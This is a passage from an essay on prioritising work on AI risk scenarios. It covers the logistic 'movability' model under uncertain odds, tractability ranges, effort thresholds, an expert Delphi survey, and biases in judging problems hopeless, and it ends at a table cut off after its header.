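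As Dickens notes, the joint probability of the assumptions matters, rather than their number. Three independent assumptions that are each 90% likely have a 73% chance of all being true, so they are far safer than a single assumption that is 10% likely. Coral's allowance of one assumption per lifetime is therefore too strict for likely assumptions and too generous for very unlikely ones.

Some assumptions are unavoidable because success requires several things to go right. Ladish distinguishes these from "comfortable improbabilities", which people adopt because the alternative is unpleasant. He thinks it is legitimate to work on one necessary part of a plan even if the other parts will probably not come together in time. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* similarly suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people working on one of several factors that multiply together should act as if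 they are optimistic about the others.

Suppose avoiding catastrophe takes both a technical method and an international agreement, and a researcher thinks the chance of an agreement is equally likely to be 2% or 80%. About 98% of the expected benefit of the technical work then comes from the case where the chance is 80%, so the researcher should design the method for that case. But to decide whether to work on the method at all, the researcher has to use the average chance, 41%.

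### When survival itself looks unlikely

Some people think that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. If they want to make the long-term future better, rather than make survival likelier, their work can pay off only if humanity survives against their expectations. Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025) separates these two aims with a simple model:

$$\text{expected value}=S\times F$$

Here $S$ is the chance that humanity survives and $F$, for "flourishing", is how good the future will be if it does. If $S$ is 80%, removing all the risk would multiply the expected value by only 1.25. If $F$ is a tenth of what it could be, raising it to its maximum would multiply the value by ten. If $S$ is 1%, survival work could in principle multiply the value by 100, but work on flourishing might still look better to someone who thinks the best futures are several hundred times as good as middling ones.

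Planners are right to design work on flourishing for the worlds where people survive, since it does nothing in the others. But survival would surprise a pessimist, and the worlds where it happens may look very different from the one the pessimist expects.

One problem is that worlds where humanity survives are stranger than the ones planners expect. Humanity may have survived because terrorists destroyed the data centres, someone used AI to stage a coup, or civilisation collapsed before anyone could finish building the machines. Present trends are a poor guide to how to help people in such worlds. Assuming survival can also change a planner's moral beliefs. Suppose a planner gives 20% credence to humans being special, in a way that makes human-level machines hard to build and animals less important morally. If humans are special, the planner thinks survival has a 50% chance and there is a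 10% chance that animals matter as much as people. If humans aren't special, survival has a 10% chance and there is a 60% chance that animals matter as much. Survival then has an 18% chance overall, and assuming survival lowers the planner's credence that animals matter as much as people from 50% to 32%.

Surviving worlds also differ more from one another. Humanity might survive because governments responded to early warnings with unusual good sense, or because they blundered into a nuclear war that stopped AI development. A reform that moves power from AI companies to governments would probably improve the future in the first case and worsen it in the second. If most of the likely worlds end in extinction, the surviving worlds may be unlikely ones with little in common, and a planner will struggle to find work that helps in all of them.

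Someone who thinks that current AI policy leads to extinction should expect that, if humanity survives, a large disruption of that policy will have saved it. That disruption may also undo earlier work, including careful improvements to today's rules.

These problems are weaker if survival depends on luck in one detail. For example, survival might depend only on the random numbers used to start training one AI system, with a 1% chance that they lead to a safe system. The surviving worlds would then be ordinary in every other respect, and existing knowledge would still apply. Someone who thinks the three problems are serious can accept this case and still expect that, on most views of the risk, more of the surviving worlds would be strange overall than lucky in a single detail.

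Whether most surviving worlds are strange depends on how likely ordinary worlds are to survive. Suppose 95% of the probability lies in ordinary worlds with a 1% chance of survival, and 5% in strange worlds with a 50% chance. About 72% of the surviving worlds are then strange. If ordinary worlds instead have a 10% chance, about 79% of the survivors are ordinary, though extinction is still the likely outcome overall. Holden Karnofsky argues for something closer to the second case in *Success without dignity* (2023). He sees a real chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the safety field hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries. The three problems therefore matter much more for people who are nearly certain of doom than for people who only think it likely.

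### Hedging for the worlds that survive

*Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* (2026) defends planning for survival even though its author expects an AI race that is disastrous for humanity and that one person can't do much about. The author still looks for value in the minority of worlds where the disaster doesn't happen. The essay compares this to taking an umbrella on a hike when the forecast gives a 10% chance of rain, since the umbrella won't change the weather but will make a rainy hike better.

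The author and their spouse sold their OpenAI shares in 2025, mostly because they thought that if they were still around to enjoy the money in 2040, the shares would probably be worthless by then. Conditioning on survival is right for this kind of decision. Suppose the shares would be worth $200 in the worlds where everyone soon dies and nothing in the worlds where people survive, and a buyer offers $100 today. Anyone saving for 2040 should sell if there is any chance of survival, because they would not live to spend the $200.

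The author has also planted two avocado trees grown from seed, which usually take about a decade to bear fruit. The three problems hardly affect the trees, because their value depends on only a few features of the surviving world. Someone has to be there to eat the fruit, but it doesn't matter who governs or why the AI race stopped. The value of a detailed AI policy reform depends on far more features of that world. The pessimist's objections therefore count heavily against trying to steer institutions after an unknown upheaval, and much less against simple hedges that would be useful in many worlds.

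The share sale was riskier because it relied on a guess about why humanity would survive. If alignment turned out to be easier than expected, OpenAI might be worth more than ever in 2040. The author also hedged by attending an event on biological risk, which they considered only a small part of the expected future but one they could plausibly affect. The risk proved harder to affect than they had hoped.

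The author still uses the odds of survival to decide how much to invest in the future at all. A tree or a cleaner park will probably benefit fewer people if the world is unlikely to last. If the chance of survival falls from 50% to 5%, the expected value of the tree falls tenfold. Enjoying the present therefore becomes relatively more attractive, and the author reports playing a lot of video games. This reasoning doesn't apply in the same way to work that makes survival more likely. Adding one percentage point to the chance of survival is worth just as much at 5% as at 50%, although the logistic curve suggests that the point will be harder to gain.

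## How much does difficulty lower the value of working on a problem?

The formula $p(1-p)$ gives a scenario's movability if the planner knows its default odds, but nobody knows those odds precisely for an AI scenario. Someone who calls a scenario hopeless may be certain that its odds are terrible, or may only mean that terrible odds are their best guess. The next unit of effort can be worth dozens of times more in the second case than in the first.

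Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* uses a city council vote to introduce the problem. A campaigner gives a bill even odds of passing in each of two versions. In the first, the councillors are undecided and will vote on their own judgment. In the second, the mayor has probably already taken a firm position that most councillors will follow, but the campaigner doesn't know which side the mayor is on. Lobbying a few councillors looks useful in the first version and close to useless in the second.

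Forethought asks whether the long-term future is like the second vote. It defines flourishing as reaching a mostly great future, given that humanity survives. Forethought treats the objective chance of flourishing, $p$, as the fraction of surviving runs that would flourish if history were rerun many times from today, with differences too small for anyone to notice. In a short summary of the note, Forethought explains that a person could give flourishing a 10% chance because the outcome really is open, or because they are about 90% sure that humanity is doomed to a poor future and put most of the remaining 10% on a great one being guaranteed. Someone who wants to change the outcome, rather than only bet on it, needs to know which of these is the reason.

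### The hidden-difficulty model

Carlo Leonardo Attubato proposed the formal model in Forethought's note. It starts from the logistic curve, on which a unit of effort that adds $\alpha$ to the log-odds of a good outcome raises its chance by about $\alpha\,p(1-p)$. The new step is to admit that $p$ is uncertain and to average over everything the planner thinks it might be. If $\alpha$ doesn't depend on $p$, it comes out of the average:

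$$\mathbb{E}[\alpha\,p(1-p)]=\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}[p]-\mathbb{E}[p^2]\right)$$

Write $\bar p$ for the mean of $p$. The variance of $p$, which measures how spread out the planner's beliefs are, equals $\mathbb{E}[p^2]-\bar p^2$. Substituting for $\mathbb{E}[p^2]$ gives

$$\text{expected movability}=\alpha\left[\bar p(1-\bar p)-\mathrm{Var}(p)\right]$$

The first term is the movability a planner would calculate by treating the mean as the true value of $p$. Uncertainty then subtracts the variance, which is never negative, so for a given mean, uncertainty can only lower expected movability. Expected movability falls to zero if the planner is sure that $p$ is either 0 or 1, even without knowing which.

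The table applies the formula to five sets of beliefs. The penalty is the share of movability a planner loses by replacing the known mean with the full range of beliefs.

| Belief about $p$ | Mean | Movability if the mean were known | Expected movability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25α | 0.25α | 0% |
| Anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 0.5 | 0.25α | 0.167α | 33% |
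| Jeffreys prior | 0.5 | 0.25α | 0.125α | 50% |
| Even split between 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.25α | 0.0475α | 81% |
| 80% on 0.001, 20% on 0.3 | 0.061 | 0.057α | 0.043α | 25% |

The Jeffreys prior is a U-shaped curve that statisticians use when they know almost nothing about a probability. Forethought starts from it because someone radically unsure about flourishing shouldn't consider odds of 10,000 to 1 vastly less plausible than even odds. The flat distribution in the row above implies that they are.

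Forethought then adjusts the curve in two steps. It first considers all civilisations at roughly our stage of technology, and puts most of its credence on very few of them flourishing. It then narrows the group to civilisations indistinguishable from ours. Forethought thinks this makes the beliefs somewhat more moderate, since our world is neither on an obvious course towards a rigid global government nor conspicuously wise and cooperative, although narrowing could also make them more extreme by removing the variety between civilisations. In the final distribution, most of the credence lies close to zero, perhaps 10% lies between 0.1 and 0.95, and there is a small bump near 1.

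With these beliefs, the penalty for work on flourishing is about 60%. Forethought was struck by how small the penalties are, even for distributions on which the outcome looks almost totally predetermined. The Jeffreys prior helps to explain this, because 59% of its credence lies between 0.1 and 0.9, where effort has the most effect, even though it looks polarised on a graph. A symmetrical curve of the same family would produce a 90% penalty only if about 78% of its credence lay below 0.01 or above 0.99. Forethought's own distribution has much less credence in the middle, but its mean is also low, which already limited how much effort could change the outcome.

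The same reasoning applies to survival, though Forethought expects a smaller penalty there because people know more about it. Nuclear near misses, for instance, are evidence that survival was never guaranteed. On Forethought's numbers, survival work now looks about twice as good relative to flourishing work as it did before.

To see how much that matters, return to the model $S\times F$, with $F$ now standing for the chance of flourishing, and suppose that a unit of effort shifts the log-odds of either by the same amount. If both chances were known, the ratio of the good done by a unit spent on flourishing to the good done by a unit spent on survival would be

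$$\frac{\alpha F(1-F)\times S}{\alpha S(1-S)\times F}=\frac{1-F}{1-S}$$

With $S$ at 80% and $F$ at 10%, flourishing work does 4.5 times as much good as survival work. Halving that for difficulty leaves about 2.3, so flourishing work still comes out ahead. The assumption of equal shifts is much less certain than the penalty. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* estimates that flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than survival and 10 to 100 times more neglected, and a factor of two is small compared with ranges that wide.

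Besides advising optimism about the other factors in a product, Forethought suggests, as a rule of thumb, preferring problems whose difficulty is well known, all else equal, because a problem of very uncertain difficulty may already be settled one way or the other. This second rule needs care because it compares a known $p$ with an uncertain $p$ that has the same mean, and people who dismiss a scenario have rarely worked out a mean.

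### When the best guess is hopeless

Suppose a planner is 80% sure that a scenario is hopeless, with a one in a thousand chance of ending well. They give the other 20% to the possibility that the problem is merely hard, with a 30% chance of ending well. The last row of the table uses these beliefs.

If the planner used only the best guess, movability would be $0.001\times0.999\times\alpha$, or about 0.001α. The expected figure is

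$$\alpha\,(0.8\times0.001\times0.999+0.2\times0.3\times0.7)\approx0.043\alpha$$

As the model requires, uncertainty makes expected movability lower than the 0.057α that the mean would give, but in a case like this it also makes it much higher than the value at the best guess, here by a factor of about 43. Even if the planner gave the merely hard case a probability of only 5%, expected movability would be over 11 times the value in the hopeless case, and at 1% it would still be three times as high.

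In the earlier example with an easy, an effortful and a hopeless scenario, the hopeless one had known default odds of 1% and about 8% of the available influence. If the planner instead held these 80–20 beliefs about it, its share would rise to about 28%. The effortful scenario would still have the most, at about 65%. In this example, a planner who is a little unsure about the hopeless scenario's odds should still rank it second, but give it far more attention than the best guess suggests.

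About 98% of the expected movability comes from the case where the problem is merely hard. Work on the scenario should therefore be designed for that case, and its value depends heavily on whether effort would be effective there.

The formula can't be used to answer that question, because it assumes that $\alpha$ is independent of $p$. If $\alpha$ varies with $p$, a planner has to average $\alpha(p)\times p(1-p)$ over the whole distribution. In the 80–20 example, if effort has no effect in the hopeless case, perhaps because nobody knows a method, expected movability barely falls, from 0.043α to 0.042α. But if effort works normally in the hopeless case and only a tenth as well in the merely hard one, expected movability drops to 0.005α. The value of working on a scenario that might be easier than it looks therefore depends on how much extra work would help if it were easier. Extra work may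 add little if the good ending would come from market forces or luck.

Forethought also warns that $\alpha$ differs enormously between problems and can change within one problem as work goes on. The model is most useful for comparing beliefs about the same problem, or about problems where effort plausibly shifts the log-odds by similar amounts. The model also treats the outcome as simply good or bad. A reader commenting on Forethought's summary objects that the real possibilities range from technological stagnation on Earth to the settlement of many galaxies, with many orders of magnitude between them. It could be nearly impossible to turn a good future into the best one but quite easy to turn a terrible future into a mediocre one, and a single $p$ would not show this difference.

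Stakes can also vary with difficulty. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* describes a box that contains one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin toss. One pays $1,000, but the chance of solving it in an hour is below 0.1%. The other pays $1 and is trivially easy. The average prize is $500.50 and the average chance of success is about 50%, so multiplying the averages values an hour's work at about $250. The true value is less than $1, because the $1,000 prize comes only with the puzzle that is practically impossible to solve.

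If AI turns out to be extremely powerful, more may be at stake and people may also have less control over it. A planner who thinks so should multiply the stakes in each scenario by how much people can influence it, then average the results.

### How much tractability can vary

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that one problem is rarely thousands of times harder than another. The objection that some problems are that much harder, whatever the planner's doubts, would then apply to few cases. The argument assumes logarithmic returns and takes as its baseline a problem where doubling the resources has a 10% chance of success.

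A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10%. According to the essay, humanity would do much better than that on most problems that have a solution at all. Its examples, from 2022, are starting a Mars colony and solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. One doubling would almost completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but people seldom find such a problem that is also large and neglected. For most problems, then, a doubling of resources should solve between 1% and 100% of the problem. 80,000 Hours' scoring table for solvability goes down to 0.01%, so if the argument is right, its bottom rows should rarely apply.

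Suppose one scenario has 300 times the stakes of another. A planner who calls the larger problem 100 times less tractable, which would offset most of that advantage, is making a strong claim. It implies that the smaller problem is unusually easy, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that nobody has a feasible plan for the larger one.

The argument depends on logarithmic returns, and Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* explains why they are a reasonable starting point. Suppose a problem yields completely once total effort reaches some threshold, and not at all before. Nobody knows the threshold even to the nearest factor of ten, so a planner spreads credence evenly over its logarithm, between a lowest plausible value $x$ and a highest plausible value $y$. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches $z$ is then

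$$\frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

and each doubling within the range adds

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(y/x)}$$

If solving the problem could cost anything from $1 million to $1 billion, each doubling of spending adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of solving it, which happens to match the baseline in the 100x argument. For a doubling to add only 1 point, the range of plausible costs would have to span 30 orders of magnitude. Uncertainty about how hard a problem is therefore can't, by itself, make it extremely intractable.

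The possibility that a problem has no solution can greatly lower the value of working on it. In a comment on the post, its author suggests multiplying the value of the work by the probability that success is possible. If that probability is 2%, the baseline of 10% per doubling falls to 0.2%, well below the range. But a planner who uses that figure is claiming to be 98% sure that the goal is impossible, which requires a good argument about physics, politics or whatever else stands in the way.

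The logistic curve conflicts with the 100x argument only when a planner is very sure that the odds are terrible. If $R$ is the effort already spent, tractability in Forethought's model is movability times $R/(1-p)$, or $\alpha pR$. With equal $\alpha$ and $R$, a scenario known to have a 0.1% chance of ending well is therefore 500 times less tractable than one with a 50% chance. But the planner with 80–20 beliefs expects a unit of effort to remove about 0.046α of the remaining problem, compared with 0.5α in the 50% scenario. That is a difference of about 11 times, well within the 100x range.

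For some problems, the assumption of logarithmic returns fails harmlessly. Removing a pile of rubbish from a back garden costs about the same per load until it is gone, so returns are linear, and a planner can directly estimate the share solved per dollar. The failure is more serious when nobody knows how to approach the problem. Someone who wanted to work on teleportation might have to study another part of physics and hope that it led to a new theory, which is unlikely to work however much money they have.

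Readers of the essay disagreed about how much weight to put on failed attempts. One gave the example of a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a maths problem, has run out of tools and can't learn new ones. This reader thought it reasonable to put the student's chance of solving it in the next 100 hours below 1%. The essay's author replied that an estimate that low needs strong evidence, because the student might find a trick. In the end they partly agreed that the estimate depends on whether the student can learn new material. A research field usually can, so a few years without a solution are weaker evidence that a field will fail than that a lone student will.

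The 100x argument can also make broad problems look better than they are. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a 2025 post on rough calculations that use importance, tractability and neglectedness, illustrates this with a "cause-stuffing pump". If we expand a project to vaccinate 100 people to include another 100,000 who live in a war zone and are almost impossible to reach, the problem becomes about 1,000 times more important. If tractability can fall by at most a factor of 100, the project looks ten times better, although the next dollar will still go to the same 100 people.

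Tractability has actually fallen by a factor of about 1,000, because spending that used to solve the whole problem now solves a thousandth of it. A planner can make the same mistake with a scenario as broad as gradual disempowerment, by multiplying the stakes of the entire future by an optimistic guess about the share of the problem that effort will solve, when all the available projects address only a small part of it. The post recommends counting only the part of the problem that known methods could reach and lowering its importance to match. That is sound advice for estimating what a grant will do now, but it leaves out what the work might reveal about the rest of the problem.

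The 100x range is a reason not to dismiss a well-defined problem just because it feels hard. It is much weaker evidence that work on a vast, vaguely defined problem must achieve something.

### The next person and the total

People who agree that a problem is hard can still draw opposite conclusions about how much effort it deserves. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening. An optimist thinks 100 more people could eliminate the risk, each removing 0.1 percentage points. A pessimist thinks it would take 10,000, each removing 0.001 points.

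The next person does 100 times as much good on the optimist's view as on the pessimist's. But the optimist would stop hiring after 100 people, because the 101st would have nothing left to do. The pessimist would hire 10,000, as long as those people couldn't do more good elsewhere than by removing 0.001 points each. The harder problem then deserves 100 times as much effort in total, even though the next person would do more good on the easier one.

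Both conclusions are correct, but they are answers to different questions. A student choosing a career mainly needs to know what one more person will achieve, given what everyone else is doing. A government that could hire thousands of people needs to know how many it would take to finish the job and whether that is worth the cost. If an adviser tells a student that progress on a problem will be slow, the student may reasonably reply that society should put more effort into it. That can be true even if the student would do more good elsewhere.

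The student's answer also depends on what others will do later. Suppose several hundred people are about to start work on the problem whether or not the student joins them. If the optimist is right, they will solve it anyway and the student adds nothing, but if the pessimist is right, the student still removes 0.001 points. A problem that looks easy can therefore be a poor choice for someone who needs ten years of specialised training, because others may have solved it by the time the training ends. The hard problem will still be there, and will become relatively more attractive as more people work on the easier ones.

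### Thresholds

In the example with the optimist and the pessimist, every person removed the same amount of risk until none was left. Some problems instead have a threshold that effort must reach to achieve anything. A bill that falls one vote short doesn't become law, and 99 steps of a 100-step proof don't prove the theorem. *Concave and convex altruism*, an essay about increasing and diminishing returns, describes projects in which a funder first has to cross "a valley of zero marginal impact".

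When returns diminish, a funder can give the next dollar to whichever project would achieve the most with it. This rule can fail when a project needs a minimum amount of money to achieve much, because the first dollar looks worthless and the funder never gives enough to reach that threshold. The essay's alternative is to estimate what a project could achieve in a reasonably good case, how much money a proper attempt needs, and how likely that attempt is to succeed. The funder then compares projects by their average impact per dollar. If a project with a threshold is worth funding, it is usually worth funding substantially.

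When nobody knows where the threshold is, the problem looks smoother in advance. Suppose the rest of the world will spend 1,000 person-years on a research problem, and a group is considering adding 100. If the group's best guess is that the problem needs 1,050 and it treats that guess as certain, it will conclude that its work makes the whole difference. If its guess is 1,200, it will conclude that its work is useless. Neither conclusion is reasonable for a group that really thinks the problem could need anything from 100 to 10,000. Using the same formula as before, the group raises the chance of success by

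$$\frac{\ln(1{,}100/1{,}000)}{\ln(10{,}000/100)}\approx2.1\%$$

*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* recommends "moderate fatalism" about such problems, including AI alignment. Each contributor should expect to make no difference to whether the problem is solved in time, but a small chance of making the difference may fully justify the work. That chance shrinks as the plausible range of difficulty widens. If the group could narrow the range to between 500 and 2,000, its chance of making the difference would rise to about 6.9%.

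The smoothing only works if the threshold might be close, and sometimes people know that it isn't. Suppose an international agreement to slow AI development needs between 1,000 and 100,000 person-years of work, with credence again spread evenly over the logarithm, and the field will supply 200. The chance of an agreement would stay at zero if one more person joined, or even if the field doubled. But if the total reached 10,000 person-years, the chance would be 50%, an average of about 0.005 percentage points for each of the extra 9,800.

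Suppose each of those person-years could instead remove 0.002 points of equally serious risk elsewhere. A single researcher who switches to working on the agreement gives up those 0.002 points and gains nothing, but if enough researchers switch together, they do two and a half times as much good as before. Each researcher can therefore act sensibly while the field as a whole makes a large mistake.

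A single person can still help by making the others more likely to switch to the problem. If someone's organising raised the chance of reaching 10,000 person-years by one percentage point, it would raise the chance of an agreement by half a point, about 100 times what an average contributor adds. The organiser should subtract the good that the recruits would have done in their old jobs. Early work on a problem with a distant threshold should therefore probably go into plans, recruitment and institutions before a small version of the final campaign.

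Funders can reduce the risk of stopping halfway by making conditional commitments. *Concave and convex altruism* mentions platforms that hold each donor's money and return it if a project misses its target. This is harder with careers than with money, since people can't easily get back years spent on a campaign that stalled at 900 person-years. Donors may also need to save before there is anything to fund. *‘High-hanging Fruits’ and Coordination* describes a hypothetical climate technology that will become available in three years and then need a very large sum quickly, which donors can provide only if they start saving now.

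It isn't clear how common thresholds are at the level of a whole problem. 80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish, roughly logarithmically, and that returns may increase only at very small scales, if at all. It expects increasing returns to be more common within organisations. Even at small scales, early work has a compensating advantage because it reveals how solvable a problem is.

*A cause can be too neglected* argues the opposite, that a very neglected cause can offer poor returns to the next dollar. A commenter on the 100x essay said they had studied adaptation to extreme heat as a possible area for charitable giving and rejected it because they couldn't find any organisations to fund. Donors could have funded the creation of some, but the commenter doubted that returns to doing so would be logarithmic.

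Work on AI takeover once had much the same problem. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* recalls that there was almost nowhere to work or donate besides the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The writers say they were very sceptical that anyone could make progress, and that they turned out to be wrong. Years of basic research and new organisations made the area tractable, and contributors can now choose between dozens of groups. Early funding did much of its good by making later funding useful, which an estimate based only on its immediate results would have missed.

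## How reliable are judgements that a scenario cannot be influenced?

Nobody directly measures how much a scenario can be influenced, so people who call one hopeless usually rely on expert opinion, failed attempts, a shortage of good proposals, or their sense of what politicians will accept. Their judgement deserves less weight the more often they would say the same about a scenario that was hard but possible to influence.

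Suppose a planner thinks a scenario is equally likely to be hopeless or merely hard, and asks an experienced researcher which it is. If it is hopeless, there is a 95% chance that the researcher will say so. If researchers mistake a hard scenario for a hopeless one only 10% of the time, a verdict of "hopeless" should raise the planner's credence from 50% to about 90%. But if they make that mistake 60% of the time, it should rise only to

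$$\frac{0.5\times0.95}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.60}\approx61\%$$

With the default odds from the earlier example (one in a thousand if the scenario is hopeless, 30% if it is merely hard), a unit of effort is worth about four times as much when the chance that the scenario is hopeless is 61% as when it is 90%. Both error rates are invented, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the real rate without knowing which scenarios could be influenced. The best a planner can do is examine how people reach these judgements.

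### A survey of 272 experts

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues looks like promising evidence, because its panel rated each risk both with and without mitigation. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. The catastrophic level included mass deaths, huge financial losses and intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. Experts did this for two futures. Under business as usual, governments and organisations continue their existing practices and add no new measures aimed at AI. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make "pragmatic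 and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Fall in points | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | 58% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 | about 47% |
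| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% |

(The shares come from rounded figures. The first figure for misalignment is the second plus the reported fall.)

Of these five risks, power centralization fell the least, but it may not be the least tractable. Saeri and colleagues warn that their design can't separate perceived tractability from baseline severity. If mitigation removed 45% of every risk, a risk that started at 20% would fall by 9 points and one that started at 10% by only 4.5, although both would be equally tractable. Large falls may also reflect safeguards that companies are already building, in which case they would be weak evidence of what extra money could do.

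Comparing shares instead of points corrects for the different starting levels, and power centralization still comes last. But the gap between 39% and 43% is small compared with the uncertainty in the ratings. The 95% interval for power centralization under business as usual runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. Whether a risk stays above 10% isn't very informative either, since misalignment ended at 9% and power centralization at 11%. Saeri and colleagues chose 10% only as a reference level, and say that small changes to their severity scale could move a risk above or below it.

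The experts may also have had different measures in mind. The researchers described the mitigations only briefly, to avoid anchoring people on numbers that even experts would struggle to interpret. If one expert pictured voluntary standards and another the break-up of large technology companies, they would report different falls even if they agreed about what each measure would achieve. Because the mitigations had to be pragmatic, the remaining 11% is not evidence that more drastic remedies would fail.

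The study's "power centralization" is also much broader than extreme power concentration. It covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits and growing inequality as well as control by a few. One panellist called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" on the grounds that technical interventions alone would struggle to reverse it. Saeri and colleagues similarly trace its persistence to market structure and feedback between commercial and political power, and suggest competition policy and labour protections as responses. This should make funders of technical research less confident in their own tools, but it could encourage funders of competition policy.

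Saeri and colleagues propose another Delphi study to rate the mitigations themselves. This would help, but the ratings would still be opinions, and some of the reasons people misjudge difficulty would affect experts too.

### Avoiding an uncomfortable problem

People may dismiss a problem because they would rather not think about it. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit (2025) describes a year and a half of conversations about gradual disempowerment, an idea he helped introduce. He noticed that people who could reason well about other AI risks kept avoiding this one in similar ways.

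He calls one of these patterns a shell game. When he points out that automation may cost people their economic power, someone answers that the state will redistribute the wealth. When he adds that states may care less about people whose labour and taxes they no longer need, they answer that culture and democratic institutions will prevent that. When he says that culture might drift as well, they suggest that perhaps the economy or the government can solve that problem. Each answer is reasonable, but all three systems serve people partly because they depend on people, so the same change could weaken them all.

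Suppose each of the three has a 70% chance of keeping humans in power. The chance that all three fail is 2.7% if they fail independently, but 30% if they always succeed or fail together. A specialist in any one of them could easily miss this, because the problem always seems to be someone else's responsibility.

Kulveit also describes a "flinch", in which people turn from the argument to a more familiar risk, or to a side issue such as whether machines will outcompete humans at giving massages. Some alignment researchers reply more explicitly that either aligned AI will solve the problem later or everyone is doomed anyway. This reply puts all the probability at the two flat ends of the logistic curve. Kulveit answers that a powerful company or government will probably have built the aligned AI, and that weaker AI systems will already have changed what that institution wants. If so, there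 is a middle case in which earlier choices affect whose interests the AI serves.

He suspects that incentives contribute to this. AI companies made their plans around technical risks, and careers and grants in AI safety tend to reward familiar ways of thinking. If researchers share these incentives, their agreement is weaker evidence. In the example with a 60% error rate, ten independent verdicts of "hopeless" would favour that conclusion by about 99 to 1. If all ten researchers avoid the problem for the same reason, their verdicts might count as only one, which would favour it by about 1.6 to 1.

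Kulveit offers these as personal impressions and concludes that he doesn't really know what is going on. Readers of his post suggested simpler explanations. One had read the summary, found the scenario unlikely, and stopped there. Another thought people have too much to read and expect most big theories about AI to be useless. A third said other threats look more real and "more shovel-ready", and thought people were mostly making a conscious choice rather than flinching. Duvenaud, who wrote the original paper with Kulveit and others, agrees that gradual disempowerment is "much less shovel-ready as a discipline", so there is a real shortage of projects, whatever people's motives.

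One commenter on *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* described feeling this bias. The commenter thought the underlying arguments were important and didn't know how to refute them, but had no idea what to do about them and had plenty of ideas for technical alignment. This created an impulse to dismiss the problem in order to justify continuing with the clearer work. The commenter still thought it right to continue, because the technical work was going well. That decision only requires comparing what one person can achieve in each field, not believing that nobody can influence gradual disempowerment. Someone without good technical projects would have no reason to adopt that belief.

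### Choosing what is easy to study

A field can also drift towards easy problems without anyone deciding that the hard ones are hopeless. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth thinks this happens mainly through selection. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. She correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Whether his results make anyone safer is very hard to measure, so it has little effect on who stays in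 the field.

Suppose funders support 100 easy projects and 100 hard ones. Eighty of the easy projects succeed, and each removes 0.01% of the problem. Only five of the hard projects succeed, but each removes 1%. In total, the hard projects remove 5% of the problem and the easy ones 0.8%. A funder who counts successful projects would still call the hard problem intractable.

Selection also distorts the evidence about difficulty. If everyone like Alice leaves after a few months, many people will have given up on the hard problem and hardly any will have made a sustained attempt. Wentworth believes that people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc often see a way to make progress where typical recruits see none. If he is right, some problems look hopeless only because the people who tried them lacked that skill.

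In the essay, Wentworth assumes that the field is searching in the wrong place and links to his arguments for this elsewhere, though he grants that the easy problems could be the right ones. A later reviewer replied that much of what he calls streetlighting is "actually correct prioritization by tractability", and that Wentworth was wrong about some checkable facts, including the technical background of people on a well-known training programme. Another reviewer found the account of flinching insightful, but thought that researchers can do great work by following their curiosity without confronting the whole problem.

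Tractability weighting can't settle this dispute, because both sides can claim to follow it. They disagree about how much of the problem the easy work solves. A researcher who defends an easier project should be able to explain how its results would make the bad outcome less likely. If the only defence is that the project produces results, Wentworth's criticism applies.

### Treating current politics as fixed

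Many judgements that a scenario is hard to influence are forecasts about what governments and companies will accept. Events in the United States in 2026 show how quickly such forecasts can go out of date.

On 24 February, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The old policy specified the safeguards required at each level of AI capability and, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, included a commitment to pause development. Anthropic now thought some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible without collective action, which it considered unlikely soon. It described an "anti-regulatory political climate" and wrote that safety discussions had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". It therefore separated what it would do alone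 from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic still called effective government engagement achievable, but described it as a long-term project.

Seven months later, on 29 September, President Trump and leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to review the findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). On 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form an internal safety team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem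 Post).

The government had already used compulsion in June. According to Fortune (2026), it effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by putting export controls on them, then worked with the company to strengthen security before making them available. How well a pessimist's February forecast has held up depends on what it ruled out.

| Possible forecast in February 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
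|---|---|
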